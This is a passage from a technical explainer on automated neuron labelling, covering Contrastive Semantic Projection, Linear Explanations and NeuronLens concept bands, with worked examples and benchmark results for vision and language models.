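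Longer and more varied labels aren't necessarily more accurate, but the simulation score also rose significantly for all but one of the models. The largest gain, over 18%, was for the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3. One feature's top images showed women in various settings, and its contrastive examples showed mostly men. The ordinary prompt led to labels about human activity, while the contrastive prompt led to labels about women.

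The prompt requires three differences, so the model has to name three even if the grids differ in only one way, or in none that it can detect. A feature with several meanings is also a problem, because its nine top images may have no concept in common.

### Removing what the two images share

CSP's main step takes place in CLIP's vector space. For each pair, it subtracts part of the contrastive example's vector from the top-activating image's vector:

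v(γ) = φ(x⁺) − γ (φ(x⁺) · φ(x⁻)) φ(x⁻).

The bracket is the cosine similarity between φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). Multiplying it by φ(x⁻) gives the part of φ(x⁺) that points in the same direction as the contrastive example. The strength γ sets how much of that part is removed, from none at 0 to all of it at 1.

CSP then adds up the results over all K pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and scores each candidate label t:

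ϑ(γ) = Σ_k a(x_k⁺) v_k(γ)

s(t, γ) = ϑ(γ) · φ(t).

The label with the highest score wins. For a single pair, leaving out the activation weight, the score expands to

φ(x⁺) · φ(t) − γ (φ(x⁺) · φ(x⁻)) (φ(x⁻) · φ(t)).

A label's score therefore drops most when the label fits the contrastive example well and the two images are very similar. A dissimilar contrastive example lowers the score less, which partly makes up for the lack of a minimum similarity requirement.

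Suppose "carton" and "cat" have unit vectors at right angles to each other. A top-activating image has the vector 0.6 carton + 0.8 cat, which also has length one, and its contrastive example is pure cat. The cosine between the images is 0.8, so

v(γ) = 0.6 carton + 0.8 (1 − γ) cat.

| γ | Score for "carton" | Score for "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | cat |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | tie |
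| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | carton |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | carton |

The result also depends on the other candidate labels. If the list included "cat in a carton", with a vector halfway between the two, that phrase would score about 0.99 at γ = 0 and 0.71 at γ = 0.5, the highest score both times. "Carton" would score higher only when γ exceeded about 0.69. The two images don't show which label is right, so in this case the choice of γ decides whether the neuron is labeled with the object or the combination.

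Subtracting one vector from the other would remove more than projection does. It would leave 0.6 carton − 0.2 cat, which would penalize labels that mention a cat even though the top image contains one. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* tested two forms of plain subtraction, one applied to the average vectors and the other to the label scores. Both improved only modestly on SemanticLens, and CSP outperformed both.

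### Results on natural images

The main experiment covered four models: a ResNet-50, a ResNet-101 and two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP vision transformer. The TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of its largest values, while the Vanilla one uses an ordinary sparsity penalty. In each model, the researchers labelled the 200 neurons with the highest mean activation on ImageNet's validation images. They gave CSP 30 pairs of images per neuron and used the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, as the word list.

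They compared CSP with CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens and Linear Explanations, which fits labels to activations from the whole range. For generated-image activation, they took the mean activation on images generated from the label and divided it by the neuron's highest activation on the probing images. This table shows the averages over the four models, without any labels written by a vision-language model:

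| Method | Generated-image activation | AUC | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.84 | 23.7% |
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.81 | 23.3% |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 0.87 | 27.6% |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 39.5% | 0.85 | 24.4% |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 40.9% | 0.87 | 24.2% |

With full projection, CSP had the highest generated-image activation of the four methods in every model. Its lead over the next best was 3.5 percentage points for the TopK autoencoder and 3.3 for the ResNet-50, but about 1 for the ResNet-101. Its lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant when pooled over all the neurons tested. However, the neurons tested were the most active in each model, and the autoencoders have 49,152 features each, so the result may not hold for rarely active ones.

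Besides using the contrast, CSP differs from SemanticLens by weighting the images by activation. The weighting alone probably explains little of the gain for the ResNet-50, where generated-image activation was 28.2% for SemanticLens, 28.6% for CSP with γ = 0.1 and 34.4% with γ = 1. Weighting may matter more for the TopK autoencoder, where the score rose from 50.4% for SemanticLens to 52.6% for CSP with γ = 0.1, though the score rose further to 58.4% with γ = 0.9.

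One TopK feature shows the kind of mistake CSP can correct. Nearly all of its top images contained a spider, and the other methods chose labels such as "spider" and "garden spider". CSP chose "spider web", and images generated from that label activated the feature much more strongly. The contrastive examples showed spiders and insects without webs, and one of the five highest-activating images showed a web without a spider.

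Adding labels written by InternVL3 to the word list helped every method. On average, labels from the ordinary prompt raised generated-image activation by 8.0% of its previous value, and those from the contrastive prompt raised it by 10.3%, so most of the benefit came from having labels written for the images, whichever prompt was used. For CSP, the extra gain from the contrastive prompt was small but significant, and came mainly from the ResNet-50 and the TopK autoencoder.

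### Why Linear Explanations has the higher simulation score

CSP ranks first on generated-image activation but clearly below Linear Explanations on simulation score. The simulation score uses real images from the whole activation range, and Linear Explanations fits its labels to the same kind of data. CSP bases its labels on whatever distinguishes the most strongly activating images from similar ones, which favours narrower labels.

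CSP labeled a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to palm trees "thatch palm", while Linear Explanations labeled it "palm". To see how the two measures could disagree, suppose such a neuron activates at 10 for thatch palms, 5 for other palms and 0 for everything else. Suppose also that 100 real images include two of thatch palms and eight of other palms, and that images generated from "palm" show the two kinds in the same one-to-four ratio.

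| Label | Generated-image activation | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|
| thatch palm | 100% | 0.70 |
| palm | 60% | 0.94 |

The label "thatch palm" describes what activates the neuron most, but it doesn't distinguish other palms from unrelated objects such as cars and chairs. This fits the sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues, in which tests on generated images did little to penalize labels that were too narrow.

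All the simulation scores are low. Linear Explanations' single labels score 27.6%, a correlation of 0.276, which accounts for about 7.6% of the variation in activation, compared with 5.9% for CSP. Linear Explanations is therefore better over the whole activation range, but its single labels still leave most of the neuron's behaviour unexplained.

### Over-projection

Another TopK feature responded to elephants. The other methods named it correctly, but CSP with γ = 1 chose "elephant tree", a plant. The contrastive examples showed other animals in the same habitat, so the projection removed too much (over-projection), including much of the information that an elephant is an animal.

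A simplified version uses three directions at right angles: "animal", "elephant-specific" and "plant". Suppose the top image and the label "elephant" are both 0.8 animal + 0.6 elephant-specific, the label "elephant tree" is 0.8 elephant-specific + 0.6 plant, and the contrastive example is purely animal.

| γ | Score for "elephant" | Score for "elephant tree" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
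| 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The contrastive example shows that being an animal isn't enough to activate the feature. But full projection removes "animal" as if it were irrelevant, so the score no longer distinguishes an animal from a plant with a similar name. With γ = 0.5, CSP labelled the real feature "african elephant".

Lowering γ doesn't always help. For the ResNet-50, reducing γ from 1 to 0.5 lowered generated-image activation from 34.4% to 31.2%. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* leaves open how to choose γ but suggests calibrating it on held-out data.

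### The skin-lesion test

Over-projection was a bigger problem on medical images. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of CLIP made for skin lesions, using about 25,000 close-up photographs from the ISIC 2019 dataset. They labelled 64 features, using 16 top images and 16 contrastive examples for each. The basic word list had only eight diagnoses, and GPT-5.2, a chat model, wrote additional labels.

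All these photographs look much alike to CLIP. The average cosine between the top images and their contrastive examples was 0.96. For two unit vectors with cosine c, full projection leaves a vector of length

√(1 − c²) = √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28.

The shorter length does no harm by itself, because for a single pair it scales every label's score equally. But the vector has lost everything the two photographs share, including most of what CLIP recognises in the top image. What remains may be the property the neuron responds to, or it may be lighting, hair or an error by CLIP. With γ = 0.5, the remaining vector has a length of about 0.56 and still points mostly in the shared direction.

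No suitable image generator was available, so the researchers used only the simulation score, with another dermatology model judging the images:

| Method | Eight diagnoses | With labels from top images | With labels from contrastive prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5% | 22.8% | 22.9% |
| SemanticLens | 18.3% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 16.7% | 21.6% | 25.3% |
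| CSP, γ = 1 | 12.2% | 18.1% | 21.6% |

With only the eight diagnoses as labels, CSP did worse than SemanticLens, and stronger projections generally gave lower scores. This makes sense because the difference between two similar lesions is usually finer than a diagnosis, and isolating that difference doesn't help if no label describes it. Once contrastive prompting had added more specific labels, CSP with γ = 0.5 scored highest.

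That lead is tentative because it is 2.4 percentage points over CLIP-Dissect, and both scores have a standard error of more than 2 points. The researchers also tried ten values on these features, and 0.5 was the best, although they had already used it on natural images. Linear Explanations lost its advantage here, which *Contrastive Semantic Projection* attributes to the method's settings and to the features having few non-zero activations to fit.

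One feature's top images were close-ups taken with trichoscopy, a technique for examining hair and scalp, and several methods labelled the feature "trichoscopic close-up". The contrastive examples were taken with the same technique, so CSP ruled out that label and produced "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. No dermatologists assessed whether such labels are useful.

### Why this doesn't label the weak responses

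CSP uses weak activations to refine the label for strong ones. It doesn't describe what produces the weak activations. It uses only two properties of a weakly activating image, which are that its activation is below the mean and how closely it resembles one of the top images.

As a result, shuffling the activations among all the below-average images wouldn't change CSP's label, because the mean, the top images and the set of possible contrastive examples would stay the same. The shuffle would remove any pattern in the neuron's weak responses, so the label can't contain information about that pattern.

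Making the label more specific can make it fit the weak responses less well. The neuron in the earlier example responds to pets, more strongly to dogs than to cats, and its mean activation is 4.2. The cat with an activation of 4 falls below that mean, so it counts as weakly activating and would probably become the contrastive example for all three dogs. CSP would then remove what dogs and cats have in common and favour "dog" over "pet", although that cat activates the neuron at 40% of its maximum.

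## Fitting labels to the whole activation range

A label can describe weak activations only if the method uses their sizes to choose it. Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2024, treats labelling as a regression problem. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as

w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet,

and looks for the few concepts and weights that best predict the neuron's activation on all the probing images, including those that barely activate it.

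For one ResNet-50 neuron, CLIP-Dissect returned "madagascar", while Linear Explanations returned

2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal + 0.44.

A lemur is also a mammal, so a picture of one has a predicted activation of 2.12 + 0.36 + 0.44 = 2.92. The prediction is 1.63 for a drink, 0.80 for a dog and 0.44 for a car. The regression therefore gives testable predictions even for pictures that have nothing to do with Madagascar. It underestimates the neuron's highest activations, which are above 6, because it predicts the average activation for lemur pictures.

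### From concept scores to a weighted sum

The method starts with an estimate of p(t | x), the probability that concept t is present in image x, for every concept and image. One version takes these estimates from a dataset's annotations, so each is 0 or 1. For ImageNet, the concepts are the class names and broader categories such as "mammal". The other version uses SigLIP and a list of 8,438 class names, Broden concepts and common English nouns.

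SigLIP's similarity s between an image and a text is not a probability. Oikarinen and Weng convert it with

p(t | x) = σ(m(s − s₀)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, s₀ is the similarity that counts as a 50% chance, and m sets how steeply the probability changes around it. They choose m and s₀ to match ImageNet's class labels as closely as possible. With invented values of m = 50 and s₀ = 0.10, similarities of 0.16, 0.10 and 0.04 become probabilities of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05.

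The next step fits a weight w_t for every concept on 70% of the images. It minimises

Σ_x (a(x) − Σ_t w_t p(t | x))² + λ Σ_t (0.99 |w_t| + 0.005 w_t²),

where a(x) is the neuron's activation. The first part is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Oikarinen and Weng found it hard to get down to about five concepts with the penalty alone, so a search then builds the final label one concept at a time. It tries the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights, fits a small regression with each, and keeps the one that most improves the correlation on another 10% of the images. The search stops after ten concepts, or earlier if no candidate improves the correlation by more than 0.02. The remaining 20% of the images serve as the test set.

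The 0.02 rule keeps labels short, but it excludes weak responses to rare concepts, even though the method fits every image. Suppose the label already has a correlation of 0.37. Raising it to 0.39 means accounting for about 1.5% more of the variation in activation. If a new concept is unrelated to the ones already chosen and appears in a tenth of the images, it must raise the activation by 0.4 standard deviations to do this. If it appears in only one image in a thousand, like a single ImageNet class, it must raise the activation by 3.9 standard deviations.

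### Two concepts and four images

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to skiing and moderately to dogs, much like the snow and dog neuron in the ResNet-50.

| Image | Activation | p(skiing) | p(dog) | 8 × skiing | 8 × skiing + 4 × dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski race | 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Distant skiers | 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Dog on a sofa | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 4 |
| Dog behind a fence | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |

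The label "skiing" alone ranks the two strongly activating images correctly, but it predicts 0 for both dog images, the same as for an image that doesn't activate the neuron. Adding 4 × dog gives the correct intermediate activations for both dog images.

On these four images, the correlation for "skiing" alone is 0.94, which hides the failure. In a more realistic set of 100 images, with one of each skiing picture, 20 of each dog picture and 58 that don't activate the neuron, that correlation would drop to 0.46. The sum would still have a correlation of 1.

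### Simulation scores

Oikarinen and Weng labelled the second-to-last layers of five networks and measured the correlation between predicted and real activations on the test images. The figures in brackets are the average number of concepts per neuron.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations, annotations | Linear Explanations, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.187 | 0.292 (4.4) | 0.377 (4.7) |
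| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.221 | 0.339 (4.7) | 0.437 (4.3) |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | 0.230 | 0.433 (7.6) | 0.497 (6.1) |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.172 | 0.324 (2.0) | 0.349 (1.8) |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | 0.055 | 0.188 (1.5) | 0.218 (1.5) |

The SigLIP version roughly doubled CLIP-Dissect's score in most networks. Even so, a correlation of 0.377 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation. In the stricter test, which replaces a ResNet-50 neuron's activations with the predicted ones, the SigLIP version scored 0.073 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.022 for CLIP-Dissect.

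Poor labels, a poor judge or neurons without a simple description could all keep these scores low. Oikarinen and Weng believe the neurons are a large part of the problem, but their scores can't separate the three causes.

The short labels for the two vision transformers don't mean that their neurons are simple. Oikarinen and Weng think most of these neurons are either very easy or very hard to describe. One concept is enough for the easy ones, some of which had correlations above 0.9. For the hard ones, the search stops early because no concept on the list helps.

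Part of the SigLIP version's lead comes from using SigLIP as the judge, even though Oikarinen and Weng used different SigLIP models to choose the labels and to score them. When they used CLIP as the judge instead, the SigLIP version still came first, but its lead over the annotation version fell from 0.085 to 0.042 on the ResNet-50 and from 0.098 to 0.033 on the ResNet-18.

### What the extra concepts buy

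A label with five concepts has an advantage over a label with one, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested Linear Explanations limited to a single concept and scored longer labels from other methods.

| Label | Concepts | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 1 | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 4.7 and 1.8 | 0.377 | 0.349 |
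| INVERT | 1 | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| INVERT, combined classes | More than 1 | 0.234 | 0.110 |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | 15 | 0.151 | 0.057 |

On the ResNet-50, most of the gain over CLIP-Dissect comes from the additional concepts, which add 0.136, compared with 0.051 for the single fitted label. On the vision transformer, most of it comes from the single label, which adds 0.112, compared with 0.052 for the additional concepts. The single label's gain includes any effect of switching from CLIP to SigLIP, so fitting the whole range may account for only part of that gain.

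Longer labels are not always better. The fifteen-concept labels, three for each of five activation ranges, scored lower than CLIP-Dissect's single words in both networks. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because the labels use Broden's concepts, which lack most of the animal species that ImageNet networks recognise. The method that produces them also needs a grid of activations, which the last layer of the vision transformer doesn't provide. INVERT's combined classes scored higher than its single ones on the ResNet-50 but lower on the vision transformer.

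How many concepts a sum should include isn't obvious either. When Oikarinen and Weng skipped the search and took the concepts with the largest weights, going from four concepts to five raised the SigLIP version's score from 0.355 to 0.377. But each added concept gives the reader another weight to interpret. Checking a sum with human raters also requires ratings for each of its concepts. The human study by Oikarinen and colleagues covered only single concepts, so its ratings don't support the scores for full sums.

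### Sums that fit for the wrong reason

With thousands of concepts to choose from, a few will match a neuron's activations by chance. Testing on separate images helps detect these matches, because a match that exists only in the fitting images lowers the test score. It can't detect a coincidence that is present throughout the dataset.

Another ResNet-50 neuron may be such a case. The SigLIP version described it as

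4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument + 0.44.

CLIP-Dissect labelled the same neuron "lobster", but Network Dissection labelled it "hand" and MILAN "human hands". Photos of lobsters and flutes often show them in someone's hands, so the pairing could be a substitute for a property that neither term names. The test images come from the same collection as the fitting images and would also show hands, so the sum would still score well. Images of a lobster on a plate and of an empty hand would be better tests.

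The SigLIP version could have chosen "hand", because its list includes Broden's concepts. Either the neuron doesn't respond to hands, or SigLIP's score for "hand" is unreliable when a lobster is the main subject of the picture.

### Concept bands in language models

In a weighted sum, each concept adds to the activation. Another approach is to assume that each concept has its own interval of activation values. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested this assumption on language models, using texts that already had labels, such as "sports" or "business" for news articles.

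Their method, NeuronLens, collects a neuron's activations on all the training texts about concept c and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then assigns the concept the band

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ].

If the values follow a normal distribution, the band contains almost 99% of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, a language model, over 90% of neurons had activations reasonably close to a normal distribution on each of five datasets.

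To test the bands, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one concept without affecting the others. They selected the neurons with the largest average activations for the concept, in either direction. In one condition they set these neurons to zero for every text, and in the other they set each one to zero only when its value fell inside the concept's band. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for BERT, GPT-2 and Llama on news topics (AG-News) and encyclopedia categories (DBPedia).

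| Model and texts | Target concept, whole neuron | Target concept, band | Other concepts, whole neuron | Other concepts, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

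Acting on the band also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text than setting whole neurons to zero. With the encyclopedia bands, Haider and colleagues found that Llama's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 7.9. It rose to 12.2 when they zeroed the whole neurons.

Some of this pattern follows from how the method defines the band. The band contains nearly all of the target concept's values, so the effect on the target should be about the same as for the whole neuron. Some values on other texts fall outside the band and are left untouched, so less damage to those texts is also expected. The size of the reduction is more informative, because it depends on how far apart the concepts' values lie.

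Suppose a neuron's activations for business texts have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A band of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean runs from 1 to 3. If activations for sports texts have a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation, almost none of them fall inside the band. If the sports mean is 2.5 instead, about 89% of them do, and acting on the band is little better than setting the whole neuron to zero.

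Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited, but their figures vary widely. For BERT on encyclopedia categories, 86% of the pairwise comparisons between concepts showed less than 25% overlap. For Llama on emotions, only 4% of comparisons showed so little overlap, and 42% showed more than 75% overlap. The disagreement with Pichat and colleagues, who found overlapping ranges in GPT2-XL, is therefore smaller than it first appears.

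A preliminary experiment on sparse-autoencoder features of the language model Gemma-2-2B gave a similar result. With the larger of two autoencoders, acting on the band lowered accuracy on other concepts by 9.8 points, while acting on the whole feature lowered it by 17.5. The effect on the target concept was comparable. These features may therefore respond to several concepts at different strengths, even though training pushes each one towards a single meaning.

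### Whether the bands carry over to vision

Haider and colleagues tested only language models. In vision networks, the masking experiment by La Rosa and colleagues counted any changed prediction, so it shows that the network uses each activation range, but not that each range corresponds to one concept. Oikarinen and Weng's charts of the snow and dog neuron show different classes at different activations, but only for selected examples and without an intervention. A direct test would set a vision neuron to zero only when its activation falls in the range associated with dogs, then check whether the network stops recognizing dogs but still recognizes everything else.

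The formula for the band may also need changing. After a ReLU, a neuron's values can't be negative and many are exactly zero, so they don't follow a normal distribution. If dog pictures have a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the band runs from −1 to 3, which includes all the weak activations, whatever caused them. Using percentiles of the dog pictures' activations would avoid negative limits, but it wouldn't separate concepts that overlap near zero.

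NeuronLens starts with a known concept and finds the activations that go with it, so it doesn't name neurons itself. Someone must supply both the concept and the labelled examples. To label an unknown neuron, a method would have to compute bands for a long list of concepts. For images, those concepts would probably come from a model such as SigLIP.

### Concept scores for faint or partial objects

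Both a weighted sum and a band depend on knowing which images contain a concept, which is probably hardest to judge for weakly activating images. A neuron that detects dogs may respond weakly because the dog is small, distant or half hidden. If SigLIP gives the dog behind the fence a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the predicted activation in the earlier example falls from 2 to 0.4, and a correct label appears to fail at low activation.

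No published study appears to test how accurate CLIP's or SigLIP's concept scores are at different levels of a neuron's activation. The evidence on faint objects is indirect and mostly concerns CLIP:

- *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) compares the ten categories CLIP recognises best with the ten it recognises worst. The best are prominent or have little connection to other categories, while the worst are inconspicuous or usually appear alongside something else.
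- *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that an image's vector moves further from the label of any one object as the number of objects grows. With more than six to eight objects, pictures of random noise are about as close to those labels.
- *QLIP* (2025) argues that training on images of a fixed size biases CLIP's encoder towards features of a middling scale.
- *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect noisier scores for small objects. If a region's vector is an average over its pixels, and each pixel adds independent noise, a region with a quarter of the area has twice as much noise.

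SigLIP may handle secondary objects better than CLIP because it was trained differently. Oikarinen and Weng chose it partly because it scores each concept separately, which suits pictures that contain several concepts. But they matched its probabilities to ImageNet's class labels, which usually name only the main subject. In that step, a picture of a ski slope with a dog at the edge counts as "no dog", which could push the probabilities for secondary objects too low. The problem is worse in the annotation version of Linear Explanations, which sets p(dog) to exactly 0 for that picture.

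Researchers could test this directly on a dataset with human-drawn outlines. They could group images by how much of the picture the dog covers, compare SigLIP's probabilities with the outlines in each group, and repeat the comparison within each activation range of a neuron that responds to dogs. If SigLIP missed many more dogs in the lower ranges, some of the apparent failures at low activation would be errors in the concept scores.
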